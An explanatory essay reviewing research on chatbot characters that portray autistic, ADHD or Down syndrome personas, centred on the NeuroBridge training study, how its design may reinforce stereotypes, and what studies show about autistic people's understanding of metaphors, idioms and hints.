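# How AI characters with a disability can reinforce stereotypes about the people they portray

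## Chatbots that play a disabled character

An AI character, or persona, is a role with a name, a history and a manner that a chatbot plays. Researchers, teachers and designers now build characters with a disability, or a condition such as autism or ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder), so that users can practise talking to people they might otherwise rarely meet. A user who knows little about the group may assume that what the character does is true of everyone in it.

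In *NeuroBridge* (2025), Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues describe a training platform of the same name, on which non-autistic people chat with a character that the researchers made direct and literal. If a user writes "She has a chip on her shoulder", the researchers' example of a figurative expression, the character is meant to ask whether the user means a grudge or an actual chip. One of the twelve people in the user study, a young man with no prior knowledge of autistic communication, felt that the character's text comprehension was "a bit below average", especially when it took common metaphors too literally. Haroon and colleagues list him among the participants whose stereotypes about autism were reinforced.

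A clarifying question of this kind can be sensible. In a sample exchange about machine learning, the user asks a character called Julia, "Is there a way to speed up a vision model on an embedded device?" Julia asks whether he wants to know if it is technically possible or is looking for specific methods. Read literally, his question could be answered with just "yes", so a human engineer might well have asked him the same thing.

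### How a language model comes to play a character

A chatbot's replies come from a large language model (LLM), a system that has learned from large amounts of text and writes by continuing the text it receives. Developers make it play a character by giving it a prompt, which is text made up of instructions and examples.

The simplest kind of prompt describes a person. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently five models could play pupils with ADHD. One of its prompts begins "You are a student who often experiences symptoms consistent with ADHD", then says that the student makes careless mistakes, leaves projects unfinished, misplaces things, misses deadlines and interrupts people. A milder version replaces "often" and "frequently" with "sometimes" and "occasionally". The researchers took the symptoms from the World Health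 Organization's classification of diseases, and they do not claim that the result represents real pupils with ADHD. But the prompt does not mention the pupil's favourite subject, friends or strengths. If a conversation turns to any of these, the model has to invent details based on its training text, and it can repeat stereotypes from that text.

Developers can also put worked examples in the prompt for the model to imitate. For NeuroBridge, Haroon and colleagues wrote sample messages, interpretations and feedback for each situation. They kept the word "autism" out of every prompt to avoid triggering the model's existing biases about it. The model is therefore only playing someone direct and literal, and the user learns from the surrounding screen that this is supposed to be an autistic way of talking.

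*From Synthesis to Clinical Assistance* (2026), a study of software for autism therapy, uses a very different prompt. The model receives a child's name, age, gender and language level, along with past dialogue between the child and a doctor as a guide to style. Whatever the doctor writes, the model must then give an "irrelevant" reply, which can be a clearly wrong answer, a jump to the child's own interests, a mix-up of "I" and "you", or an answer repeated from earlier.

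Persona-L, a web tool for designers, lets a user choose a character's age, gender, occupation and condition, and then chat with that character. Wu, Wang and colleagues explain in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) that, for every message, the software combines the user's words with the character's profile, the conversation so far and material from a prepared collection of publicly available, real-world data. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, gives the model information beyond its training, but it helps only as far as the collection is varied and fair.

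### Where people meet these characters

NeuroBridge belongs to awareness training. Its intended users are neurotypical, which means that they are not autistic and have no other neurodevelopmental condition.

Product designers have long used personas, usually one-page descriptions of imaginary customers. *She was useful, but a bit too optimistic* (2025) distinguishes between having a language model write a description of "Alice" and having it play Alice so that designers can talk to her. The paper warns that bias in the training data could lead designers to reinforce prejudices unintentionally. *Auto-Generating Personas from User Reviews in VR App Stores* (2026) describes a system that uses app reviews to create personas with accessibility needs for students on a virtual-reality course. It reports that the personas helped students consider accessibility from a disabled user's perspective,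 but this is a finding about empathy and doesn't show how accurately the students came to understand those users.

Chatbots can play patients in clinical training. The survey *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (2026) describes virtual patients with varied symptoms and ways of talking that trainee counsellors can use to practise diagnostic interviews and crisis management. Sometimes the chatbot patient talks to another AI system instead of a trainee. In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, play an autistic child in conversation with several AI "doctors". Human experts then scored the doctors' responses.

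Teachers and course designers can both use simulated pupils. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues envisage a trainee teacher practising how to adapt a lesson for a pupil with attention difficulties before facing a real class. *DiverseClaire* (2025) uses simulated neurodivergent students to compare ordinary lecture slides for a first programming course with slides redesigned for a wider range of learners. Practising with simulated pupils can teach the wrong lesson even if it changes nobody's opinion of a group. In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out that a simulated pupil who masters a hard concept after one easy hint rewards superficial teaching.

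Companion and role-play apps such as Character.AI are the least controlled setting, since users write characters for themselves and for each other. Strangers may start chatting with a disabled character that no teacher, clinician or disabled person has looked at.

Some designers avoid role-play altogether. In *NeuroDivSim*, Beckefeld and Detjen (2026) present a design tool that has no simulated person to chat with. The language model only turns a description of a task, such as booking a hotel, into an editable list of steps and demands. Fixed rules then work out where attention might drop or errors might rise, using assumptions drawn from research on ADHD or dyslexia. Their reasons for this design include the risk of stereotyping and the record of disability simulations, exercises in which non-disabled people imitate an impairment, for instance by wearing a blindfold. Critics have found that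 these exercises can lower participants' estimates of what disabled people can do.

### Stereotypes, stigma and models of disability

A stereotype is a general belief about the members of a group, applied to individuals without regard to how they differ. Psychologists often use the word more broadly. Wu and colleagues quote a definition by James Hilton and William von Hippel that covers all of a person's knowledge, beliefs and expectations about a group, including accurate ones. The narrower sense suits this subject better, because a belief that is true of many members of a group can still be wrong about a particular person. For example, many autistic people prefer direct language, but many do not.

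Stereotypes can also be flattering. People often describe children with Down syndrome as friendly, affectionate and cheerful. Wu and colleagues treat this as a positive stereotype that denies people their individuality, because it allows them only a narrow range of feelings and one fixed personality. Some of the people who find these children pleasant and cooperative still hesitate to have them in ordinary classrooms.

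Stigma means negative beliefs, feelings and intentions towards a group, such as fear or a wish to keep away. It can decrease while a stereotype grows stronger. After talking with a likeable autistic character, someone might feel warmer towards autistic people but also be more convinced that they all talk alike. A study that measures only warmth could miss the stronger stereotype.

How a user judges a character also depends on what they think disability is. In the medical model, disability is an impairment in the person that professionals should manage or treat. In the social model, it comes from a mismatch between a person and their surroundings. On a strict medical reading, Julia's question about the vision model is a symptom, because she failed to infer an obvious request. On a social reading, the problem is the custom of phrasing a request as a different question and expecting everyone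 to work out what is meant.

Deficit framing describes a difference as a lack of ability in the disabled person. The experiment by Lai and colleagues is a fairly clear example. Their AI doctors follow Applied Behavior Analysis, a therapy that teaches through reinforcement and that some communities dispute. The researchers want to stop the doctors from going along with wrong answers, so they sort the child's troublesome replies into factual errors and evasions, and describe the evasions as attempts to "derail the instructional loop". That description may suit a drill in naming objects, but it doesn't allow for a child who has lost interest in the drill and wants to talk about trains.

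Another explanation for such moments is the double empathy problem. The sociologist Damian Milton proposed that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other because each finds the other's way of communicating hard to read. *Reframing communication between autistic people and neurotypical social workers through artificial intelligence* builds on his theory and traces these misunderstandings to differing worldviews. Haroon and colleagues conclude that neurotypical people should do some of the adapting. They object that most language-model tools in this area coach autistic people to fit in, which still treats autism as a deficit even if the coaching helps. Researchers have tested parts of Milton's theory in experiments.

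These disagreements extend to wording. Many autistic adults prefer "autistic people" to "people with autism" because they see autism as part of who they are. Haroon and colleagues, most of whom identify as neurodivergent, also use "autistic people". Organisations concerned with Down syndrome generally use "people with Down syndrome", as do Wu and colleagues. Following each group's usual wording means accepting that the two phrases do not match.

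### From one reply to a belief about a group

For a character to lower a user's opinion of disabled people, the character must behave in some way, the user must interpret that behaviour as a sign of low ability, and the user must then extend that judgement to disabled people as a group. Any of these steps can fail to happen, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A character may not behave as its prompt describes. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues ran 3,952 nine-turn conversations in which models played pupils or workers with different levels of ADHD symptoms. In free conversation, the characters with high and moderate levels showed less ADHD-like behaviour over time, according to other language models that rated the transcripts. The characters' own questionnaire answers barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the drift. Fixed questions about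 lessons, group work and homework reduced the drift by up to 97%. NeuroBridge's literal-minded character also lapsed, using a metaphor once or twice. To learn what users encounter, researchers have to read transcripts or run an audit, a systematic test that gives a model many controlled prompts and counts patterns in its replies.

A character can behave consistently and still be inaccurate. Yuan and colleagues describe a "competence paradox" in which a model that knows a subject well cannot unlearn it to play a beginner, so its mistakes may be errors added to expert reasoning. Fluent conversation makes this hard to notice. The same problem could produce a pupil who claims to have poor attention but reasons at length without a slip. One check on accuracy is an advisory board of people from the portrayed group who review the system during development. Three autistic students did this for NeuroBridge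 and recommended that the character ask "Do you mean X or Y?" when a message is unclear, because that was how they tended to handle uncertainty themselves. Their approval makes the character more credible as a portrayal of people who communicate as they do, but three students cannot speak for autistic people in general.

Users can interpret even an accurate portrayal in different ways. Someone who receives Julia's question may decide that their own message was vague, which is the response NeuroBridge is meant to encourage. A few participants instead suspected a malfunction when the character struggled with something they thought too simple to misunderstand. Researchers can distinguish these reactions from a judgement of low ability only by interviewing users or asking them directly about the character. Interpretation works differently with a positive stereotype, because the user of a relentlessly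 cheerful character has no failure to explain and may take the cheerfulness for a fixed trait.

The hardest part to establish is that users generalize from the character to the group. The design of NeuroBridge encourages this, since users are asked on screen to choose a phrasing "based on your understanding of autistic communication styles", and a user who has met few autistic people has little other experience to compare with Julia's behavior. But the participant who spoke of below-average comprehension was talking about the character. Haroon and colleagues infer that he thought less of autistic people's abilities afterwards. This is reasonable, but they asked participants about their views of autism only after the conversation. To show that the character changed his mind, they would have needed to ask him beforehand as well, and to compare his answers with those of people who had talked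 to a different character or to none.

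## NeuroBridge: a literal-minded character and what twelve users concluded

A NeuroBridge user chats with one character who often misses their meaning. Haroon and colleagues' design choices affect how often this happens, and therefore partly shape what users conclude about autistic people. Haroon, a doctoral student at Tufts University, presented the work in October 2025 at ASSETS, a conference on accessible computing, where it won best student paper.

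### How one turn works

The user starts by entering a first name, pronouns and a topic of interest. A language model uses these to invent a conversation partner and a setting. In the researchers' example, Mark enters "machine learning" and is told he has recently befriended Julia, who is keen on the subject. Participants in the study met Wendy, Jason or Autumn, among others. The characters' names and interests changed from user to user, but they all spoke in the same direct, literal way.

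Mark then types, "How can I speed up a vision model running on an embedded device?" Instead of sending this, the program uses a second prompt to have the model write three new versions with roughly the same meaning, and Mark has to pick the best one for an autistic reader. One version asks what methods he could use. The other two ask whether there is a way to do it and whether Julia knows how, and she could answer either with a bare "yes".

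A third prompt produces Julia's reply. If Mark picks the question about methods, she suggests quantization or pruning, two ways to make a model smaller, and asks if he has looked into them. If he picks one of the others, she asks what he wants to know.

Finally, the model writes feedback for Mark in a separate panel. After an ambiguous choice, he reads the two ways Julia could have taken his message, then a better version and why it is better. He also gets a ready-made reply, beginning "sorry for being unclear", that he can send to continue the conversation. After a good choice, he gets praise and an explanation of how the other two versions might have confused her. So Mark reads about a possible misunderstanding on every turn, even when Julia understood him.

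Haroon and colleagues built four scenarios into these conversations:

| Scenario | Example | Possible readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect speech act | "Can you open the window?" | A question about whether it is possible, or a polite request |
| Figurative expression | "She has a chip on her shoulder." | Something is lying on her shoulder, or she holds a grudge |
| Emoji with several meanings | A comment on a presentation, with a fire emoji | The presentation was impressive, or (sarcastically) it was poor |
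| Directness that seems blunt | "I don't like your idea at all." | A neutral opinion, or a harsh criticism |

In the first three scenarios the character may misunderstand the user, and the fourth swaps the roles. The character sends a curt message, and the user chooses among three replies, two of which treat the message as rude. If the user sends either of those, the character explains that it meant no offence.

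GPT-4o played the character and did nearly all the other writing. Haroon and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet only for the message options with emojis, because it wrote these better. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones might avoid some of the clumsy writing that participants complained about.

A later audit gives some support to the decision to keep autism out of the prompts. *Investigating Normative Bias in AI-mediated Cross-neurotype Communication* (Haroon, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o often blamed autistic characters for conflicts, although mentioning autism made some of its judgements milder. The decision also makes the portrayal's accuracy depend on the researchers' sample messages and on the people who checked the results.

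Three autistic students at Tufts checked the scenarios. They met the researchers for an hour at an early, a middle and a late stage, and each tried every scenario at least twice. Besides suggesting the clarifying question, they wanted the feedback to spell out exactly how an autistic person might interpret a message. They agreed that two of the three options in each scenario could cause a misunderstanding. They also recognised the tone of the character's blunt messages from their own lives, where it had sometimes provoked bad reactions. This is good evidence that such misunderstandings happen to some autistic people. But the students judged whether each example was plausible, not how often a neurotypical person should expect it in an ordinary chat.

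### How the design sets the rate of misreading

In an early version of NeuroBridge, only every other message triggered a scenario. The filler turns in between made the conversation flow more naturally but nearly doubled the time it took, and Haroon and colleagues eventually removed them. In the study, every turn after two practice messages contained a scenario.

An imaginary user who picks options at random illustrates the effect, though the numbers are not results from the study. Each participant went through every scenario twice, which makes eight turns. Six of these are language rounds, where the character may misread the user and two of the three options are ambiguous. The random user would therefore send an ambiguous message, and be misread, in an average of 6 × 2/3 = 4 of the eight turns. The two rounds about bluntness add nothing to this total, because in those the user may misread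 the character. The number would vary by chance, but about nine in ten such users would see at least three misreadings.

Small changes to the design would alter the rate considerably:

| Design (illustration, user choosing at random) | Turns | Expected misreadings | Share of turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As used in the study | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| With a filler turn for every scenario | 16 | 4 | 25% |
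| With one ambiguous option in three | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| With both changes | 16 | 2 | 12.5% |

The character is equally literal in every row. But a user who estimated from the conversation how often autistic people misunderstand others could get a figure four times as high with the first design as with the last.

Real participants did better than chance. Haroon and colleagues observed that most chose the best option when a similar scenario came up again, often citing the earlier feedback. A participant who guessed in the first three language rounds and chose correctly in the other three would see about two misreadings. The researchers do not report how many each participant saw, so readers cannot check whether those who saw more misreadings thought less of the character's abilities.

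The options also added ambiguity that was not in users' own messages. Mark's original question was clear enough for a literal-minded engineer to answer straight away, but Mark could not send it, and two of the three replacements were worse. One participant complained of being "forced into a series of bad options". Users knew the program was rewording their messages, but they may not have considered that this made Julia seem easier to confuse than she would have been in an unedited conversation.

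The emojis added by the model caused the most trouble, and six of the twelve participants found that they often seemed random or unrelated to the message. One described a crystal ball and an alien as "super, super, weird" and said he would not have understood them without the feedback. Another thought that some of the emojis would confuse neurotypical people just as much as autistic people. Almost any reader would have asked for clarification in those turns. But the users had gone into the exercise expecting to learn about autistic communication, so they could easily count the confusion as an example of it.

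Errors of this kind also carried over from one step to the next. Haroon and colleagues found that when the model wrote poor options, its explanations of why they might confuse someone tended to be unconvincing. Users were still somewhat willing to believe that a mistaken reading might be valid, because much of the material was open to interpretation. A bad emoji could therefore leave users with a false belief about autistic people that no one involved in the design held.

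A training exercise can reasonably include so many misunderstandings, because people use it to practise difficult moments and a ninety-minute session leaves little time for small talk. Flight simulators also contain far more emergencies than a pilot would normally meet. But pilots know from ordinary flying that engines rarely fail, while someone who has never knowingly talked to an autistic person has no comparable experience to correct the impression that misunderstandings are this frequent.

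### What participants concluded about ability

Haroon and colleagues recruited the twelve participants with flyers around the Tufts campus. They chose three people from each of four levels of familiarity with autistic communication, ranging from no knowledge to in-depth knowledge or experience. All but one were under 25. Participants explained their choices aloud as they used the platform, then answered interview questions, and then rated eleven statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree).

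Most of the twelve users liked NeuroBridge. They agreed that it had helped them recognise differences between autistic and non-autistic communication (a mean of 5.83), and they preferred it to awareness blogs and videos (5.92). In the interviews, nine said it had helped them understand how an autistic person might interpret language differently. Several of these interpretations had never occurred to them but seemed obvious afterwards.

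These answers are encouraging, but they cannot rule out stereotyping. A participant who concluded that "autistic people take language literally" would probably agree strongly that the simulation had taught them about differences in communication, and so would one who had learned that some autistic people do this in some situations. Haroon and colleagues stress that these traits do not apply to every autistic person, and that even people with a direct and literal style may not find the four scenarios difficult. None of the survey statements with reported averages covered how widely participants thought the character's behaviour applied.

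Of two other statements that dealt more directly with views of autism, participants gave a mean rating of 6.42 to "autism can be viewed as a social difference that needs understanding by others". But they also tended to agree, with a mean of 5.33, that social skills training, including training in nuanced language, can benefit autistic people. Haroon and colleagues see some tension between the two, because NeuroBridge is meant to shift the work of adapting towards neurotypical people.

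The second result is hard to interpret. Participants might agree because they think autistic people lack an ability they ought to have. They might equally think that neurotypical people should adapt but mostly won't, so training would make an autistic person's life easier in the meantime. It is also easy to agree that training merely "can be beneficial". Opinions varied much more than on the first statement, with a standard deviation of 1.83 compared with 0.90. The mean of 5.33 is consistent with deficit framing but is weak evidence for it on its own.

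In the interviews, one participant, P10, judged the character's comprehension "a bit below average". P9, who had in-depth knowledge of autistic communication, did not share that judgement but worried that other users might mistake literal interpretations for a sign of lower intelligence. She wanted the feedback to state more firmly that interpreting language literally is a difference and not a deficiency.

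P2 and P6 objected to the portrayal itself. They could not see why a thumbs-up or fire emoji would be hard to understand, and they wondered whether the AI was underestimating autistic people's ability to interpret symbols. P6, who had grown up with an autistic father, was still willing to learn from the program. Earlier, she had accepted its feedback about a chicken emoji and admitted that she had never thought of the alternative reading.

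Haroon and colleagues write that some participants came away with reinforced stereotypes. But of the four people they discuss, only P10 expressed a low opinion of the character's ability. P9 predicted that others would, while P2 and P6 suspected that the program was being unfair to autistic people. The study is therefore much better evidence that the problem can occur than that it is common.

The autistic advisers would have disagreed with P2 and P6 about the emojis. During development, they reviewed several of the examples that participants later found too simple to misunderstand, including one with a basic emoji, and said that something can look simple and still be confusing in a particular context. Haroon and colleagues take the disagreement as a sign that neurotypical people struggle to notice when their own expressions are unclear. That may be right for many of the examples, and P9 also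 accepted that the emojis could confuse people in some contexts. But the advisers confirmed only that a confusing context exists. Finding out whether autistic people in general take emojis and metaphors literally would require research with far more than three people.

P9 also thought it helped when the character slipped and used a metaphor itself, because this showed users that an autistic person can understand and use figurative language while generally preferring to avoid it. If she is right, a failure to follow the design made the portrayal less stereotypical. An occasional metaphor makes the character's literalness look more like a habit or a preference than a fixed inability. However, P9 knew a lot about autism before she started, and a beginner might just as easily attribute the metaphor to a software glitch.

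The bluntness scenario carried a different risk, that users would come to see autistic people as rude or difficult. Five participants called the character's supposedly blunt messages neutral, factual or reasonable, and were surprised to see suggested replies such as "What's with the attitude?" In these cases the program offered users a hostile interpretation that they had not thought of. On one occasion the character offered to describe its experiences because they were interesting, then abruptly said they were not interesting and asked why the user wanted to know, which confused the participant. Someone with no other experience of autistic people could have mistaken the language model's incoherence for autistic directness.

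This scenario also produced all of the defensive reactions to feedback. P10 said that some lines felt almost like an attack on how a person talks. P12 felt that the feedback focused too much on his character, Autumn, and left him "playing to Autumn's whims". P7, whose sister is autistic, thought the feedback should first acknowledge that frustration is normal and then suggest how to do better. Haroon and colleagues wrote the feedback to make neurotypical users take some responsibility for misunderstandings, but a few users felt, at least briefly, that they had to appease the character.

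### Trust among users new to autism

Several participants were sceptical at first because they knew an AI was behind the simulation, but most of them changed their minds. P5 found the character "almost creepily realistic", and the average agreement that its responses felt natural and realistic was 5.50. Four participants said nothing else they had tried came as close to a conversation with an autistic person. One of them, P7, had grown up with an autistic sister, so he can hardly have meant that this was his only such experience. He said this kind of interaction was probably as close as a simulation could get.

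Haroon and colleagues noticed this trust particularly among people who knew little about autism. P11, who had no prior knowledge, said they were open to the feedback because they did not consider themselves knowledgeable. That is sensible if the feedback is good, but P11 could not tell whether it was, and neither can most of the people NeuroBridge is meant for.

Participants also trusted the feedback because it seemed logical. Mark's feedback explains what he probably meant, how Julia might take it, and how he could phrase it better. He can check for himself that "Is there a way to...?" has two possible meanings, but not whether autistic people often have trouble with that phrasing. Because the first point is clearly correct, he may accept the second without noticing that it needs separate evidence.

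P7's approval deserves more weight than a beginner's because he could compare the character with his sister. But she was his only point of comparison, and he said he had to suspend disbelief to get anything out of the exercise. P7, P8 and P11 all thought the simulation could not replace hearing from autistic people directly. Participants suggested adding more characters with different styles and linking to first-hand accounts by autistic people, but Haroon and colleagues have not tested either idea.

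With only three people at each level of familiarity, the study is too small to establish that beginners trust such characters more than experienced people do. P7 and P9, who had in-depth knowledge, were also impressed by the realism. The beginners had no way to correct the portrayal when it went wrong, whereas P6 did so by questioning the thumbs-up.

### When doubts about the machine reach the people it portrays

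A user who trusts the character may believe too much of what it does. Haroon and colleagues suggest that distrusting it may also leave a user with a lower opinion of autistic people. A few participants suspected a malfunction when the character failed to understand something apparently obvious, and from this they conclude that participants' views of the model's abilities sometimes harmed their views of autism.

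It isn't clear that a suspected malfunction has to do this. Someone who blames the software can explain the character's behavior without concluding anything about autistic people. P2 and P6 seem to have reasoned roughly this way when they wondered whether the AI was underestimating people. Doubt about the software would affect a user's view of autistic people only if the user stopped separating the program from the person it is playing. They might, for example, start by thinking that the chatbot is a bit dim and later remember only that the autistic character seemed dim.

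A literal-minded character makes that confusion more likely, because people already expect computers to take words literally. If Julia misunderstands a metaphor, her reply looks like a chatbot error and also fits a stereotype of autistic people as robotic. The user cannot tell from the reply alone whether the model failed or worked as designed.

People who build chatbots and robots describe unwanted behaviour in similar terms. For *I Hadn't Thought About That*, Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 researchers, designers and engineers in the United States who work on human-like AI. The interviewees most often complained that their systems could seem "uncanny". One considered text-only communication "overly robotic", and another believed that monotone advice would make a system seem less human. A third described a robot that seemed more like a child than a caregiver.

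Rizvi and colleagues point out that people use much the same language to belittle autistic people, often calling them robotic, childlike or unable to sense what others are feeling. The overlap extends to ordinary preferences, such as communicating by text, which many autistic people like because it is clearer and puts them under less social pressure. A developer who treats text as a robotic form of communication is unintentionally likening those people to machines.

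The interviewees were talking about their products, but the researchers made the comparison with autistic people themselves. It shows that people use the same words for disappointing machines and for a stigmatised group. That makes the spillover in NeuroBridge easier to believe, but Rizvi and colleagues did not observe anyone transferring an opinion from a chatbot to autistic people. A study could look for this by showing two groups of users the same replies from Julia and telling only one group that a machine had written them. If that group thought less of autistic people afterwards, doubts about the machine would be a likely cause.

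Twelve of the 16 developers believed that their work would not influence how users, or other researchers building on it, view communication between humans. This concern is hard to avoid with a character whose whole purpose is to show users how a group of people communicates, though it may seem remote to someone making a customer service bot.

NeuroBridge almost reverses the usual arrangement in research on robots and autism. Rizvi's doctoral dissertation, *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), reviewed studies of robots designed for autistic people. The more human-like robots tended to act as mentors, diagnosing autistic people or coaching them towards conventional "human" behaviour. Most of the studies did not involve autistic people in the design, and nearly a fifth did not include their perspectives at any stage. Haroon and colleagues consulted autistic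 advisers from an early prototype onwards and made the neurotypical user the learner. But they also cast a machine as the autistic person, which repeats the old comparison between autistic people and machines in another form.

Rizvi and colleagues would like to see more neurodivergent behaviour in human-like AI, because neurotypical people currently get few chances to see autistic traits in systems that are supposed to seem human. They do not conclude that developers should avoid characters like Julia. On this view, such a character could make directness seem less robotic. I expect this to work best when users see her as a friend with a particular way of talking, who knows a great deal about machine learning and occasionally asks what they mean. It seems less likely to work when half of the conversation is misunderstandings.

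### The limits of the study and a later experiment

Haroon and colleagues tested NeuroBridge on students and others who answered a flyer at one university. They acknowledge that people of other ages and backgrounds might be less open to changing their minds. They also relied mainly on self-reports, and participants may not have disclosed everything they thought. After a session on understanding autism, few people would readily tell a researcher that autistic people now seemed less capable to them. Participants completed the survey after the interview, so talking about the experience could also have influenced their ratings.

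The larger gap is still that the study had no baseline measurement and no control group. Without them, nobody can separate the effects of the literal character, the feedback, and spending an hour and a half thinking about autism. The high rating for autism as a social difference has the same weakness as P10's remark, because participants might have given that rating before they started.

*NeuroWise* (Tang, Mo and colleagues, 2026) later filled part of this gap with an experiment that randomly divided 30 neurotypical adults into two equal groups. Everyone chatted with Alex, a simulated autistic partner. In the scenario, the user has just disrupted Alex's Friday pizza routine by bringing home strong-smelling Thai food. One group had only the chat, while the other also saw an estimate of Alex's stress, explanations of what Alex might be experiencing, and suggestions about how to respond.

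Before and after the chat, participants rated their agreement with two statements on a seven-point scale. One was that most communication problems would disappear if autistic people followed typical social rules, and the other was that people with good intentions need not change how they communicate. Tang and colleagues treat agreement with these statements as deficit framing. Average agreement rose by 0.30 points in the group that only chatted and fell by 0.63 in the group that also had extra help. The difference between the two changes was statistically significant (p = 0.02).

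The rise in scores after the plain chat suggests that a difficult conversation with a simulated autistic person can make attitudes worse. But the rise is small, and the significance test compares the two groups with each other, so it does not establish that the chat alone raised the scores. A third group that answered the questions twice without meeting Alex would have helped. Both statements are also about who should adapt, so a participant could firmly reject them and still believe, as P10 did, that autistic people are worse at understanding text.

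Tang and colleagues argue that explanations keep users from blaming the autistic partner when a conversation goes badly. NeuroBridge users already received explanations after every scenario, and many found them the most useful part. But one user, P10, still thought the character's comprehension was below average.

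## Do autistic people take metaphors and emojis literally?

Someone who watches a character like Julia misread a metaphor might conclude that some autistic people prefer literal wording, that autistic people cannot understand figures of speech, or that a person who takes a phrase literally is not very bright. Research supports the first conclusion. It contradicts the second, although autistic people score lower on average on tests of figurative language, and it gives little reason to believe the third.

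### The average gap on figurative language

Psychologists usually test understanding by asking autistic and non-autistic people to explain a metaphor, an idiom or an ironic remark, or to pick its meaning from a list. *Making Sense of the Word and the World* (Kalandadze et al., 2019) pooled 41 such studies, covering 1,119 autistic people with intelligence in the normal range and 978 non-autistic people. On average, the autistic groups scored 0.57 standard deviations lower. A standard deviation measures how far individual scores typically lie from the average, and by a common rule of thumb a gap of 0.5 is medium and one of 0.8 is large.

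The gap was 0.92 when the researchers matched the two groups only on age, but it almost disappeared, at 0.06, when they matched them on language ability, using tests of skills such as vocabulary and grammar.

This fits a 2012 argument by Gernsbacher and Pripas-Kapit, whom Kalandadze quotes. They pointed out that anyone who has difficulty with language in general, autistic or not, will also have difficulty with metaphors and idioms. Some autistic people do have general language difficulties, and they lower the average of any group they are in. If that is the whole explanation, autism involves no specific difficulty with figures of speech.

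But studies that matched the groups on both age and language still found a gap of 0.55. Kalandadze and her co-authors offer two possible reasons. In some of the studies that matched on language alone, the autistic participants were slightly older, which may have helped them, so the estimate of 0.06 could be too low. Many of the studies that matched on both used verbal IQ tests, which Gernsbacher and Pripas-Kapit believe overestimate autistic people's language skills, so the estimate of 0.55 could be too high.

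In a 2020 meta-analysis, Morsanyi and colleagues examined only metaphor and included only studies that matched the groups on both age and verbal ability. They found a gap of 0.76, though it was smaller or absent among participants with high intelligence.

Kalandadze also ran her own experiment, later published in *Metaphor Comprehension in Individuals with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Kalandadze, Braeken and colleagues, 2021). On a multiple-choice metaphor test, 28 autistic children and teenagers scored 0.66 standard deviations below 31 non-autistic peers. After the researchers allowed for differences in vocabulary, grammar and reasoning about word meanings, the gap fell to 0.32 and was no longer statistically significant. It would be safer to conclude that language explains about half of the difference than to conclude, as people often do, that it explains all of it, because an experiment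 with 59 participants could easily miss a real gap of 0.32.

According to *Online Metaphor Comprehension in Adults with Autism Spectrum Disorders*, studies of metaphor mostly involve people with average language skills, although an estimated 25 to 30% of autistic people speak little or not at all. The findings are therefore most relevant to a character like Julia, who writes fluently about machine learning. The gap in understanding metaphors also tends to be smallest for people with her language skills.

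Autistic people also produce metaphors. *Shutdowns Are Like You're Stuck on the Blue Screen of Death* reports that autistic adults used figurative language to describe shutdowns without being prompted. Its title compares a shutdown to a computer crash. The paper also cites two studies in which autistic children and adults were better than matched peers at inventing new metaphors.

Familiar idioms can also be learned like any other vocabulary. *Opening New Worlds of Meaning*, a review of teaching studies, found that autistic children and teenagers can learn figurative language when taught. Kalandadze advises teachers and parents not to avoid figures of speech, because children who never hear them cannot learn them. NeuroBridge encourages its users to do roughly the opposite. Both can be sensible, since a teacher wants a child to learn the phrase, while a colleague just wants to be understood.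 But autism alone doesn't explain why an adult character has never come across "a chip on her shoulder", so the character needs some other reason, such as limited reading or a different first language.

### What an average gap says about one person

Suppose non-autistic people average 50 on a metaphor test, with a standard deviation of 10, and their scores follow a bell curve. Autistic people's scores have the same spread but average 0.57 standard deviations lower, at 44.3.

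The two curves overlap a great deal. About 28% of autistic people score above 50, the non-autistic average, and about 28% of non-autistic people score below 44.3, the autistic average. If someone picked one person at random from each group, the autistic person would score higher about 34 times in 100. If someone had to guess from a single score which of two equally large groups it came from, the best strategy would be right only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

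The same calculation for the other gaps that Kalandadze reports gives quite different pictures:

| Comparison | Gap in standard deviations | Autistic people above the non-autistic average | Chance that a random autistic person scores higher than a random non-autistic person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups matched on language | 0.06 | 48% | 48% |
| All studies | 0.57 | 28% | 34% |
| Groups matched on age | 0.92 | 18% | 26% |

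These percentages are approximate, because real scores do not follow perfect bell curves. But even with the largest of the three gaps, nearly a fifth of autistic people score above the non-autistic average. A user who hears that someone is autistic can guess a little better how that person might do on such a test, but should be ready to drop the guess after a few minutes of conversation.

The gap in test scores also doesn't measure how often people misunderstand figures of speech in daily life. Researchers choose test items hard enough to produce errors, because a test that everyone passes cannot show a difference. Someone could score well below average and still understand nearly every idiom in an ordinary chat. Portraying a character who misunderstands half of what they read therefore requires more evidence than a lower average on metaphor tests.

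### Requests, hints and a preference for certainty

The indirect request is the NeuroBridge scenario with the weakest support. *Autistic and non-autistic adults use discourse context to determine a speaker’s intention* summarises earlier experiments in which autistic children and adults recognised conventional requests phrased as questions. In one, by Paul and Cohen, autistic adults with a mental age of four to seven understood that "Can you color the circle blue?" can be a request.

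Another experiment, by Ozonoff and Miller, found the opposite of literal-mindedness. Their autistic participants were more likely to treat "Can you...?" as a request when the context suggested a question about ability. A realistic autistic character would normally understand "Can you open the window?" as a request and open it.

Hints are harder, because the listener has to work out a meaning that isn't stated. If someone invited to a party replies "I have an exam tomorrow", the answer is probably no. Wilson and Bishop (2020), in *Judging meaning*, showed 71 autistic and 120 non-autistic adults short cartoon conversations and asked about the implied meaning. Participants could answer "yes", "no" or "don't know". The autistic adults averaged 22.3 correct answers out of 36, and the non-autistic adults averaged 28.9.

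This gap of 1.25 standard deviations is larger than any of Kalandadze's averages, and weaker general language skills cannot easily explain it. The autistic adults knew more words than the non-autistic group, and their grammar scores were only slightly lower. They also did nearly as well as the non-autistic group when the answer was explicit. Even so, the two groups' scores overlapped, ranging from 10 to 35 in the autistic group and from 8 to 36 in the non-autistic group.

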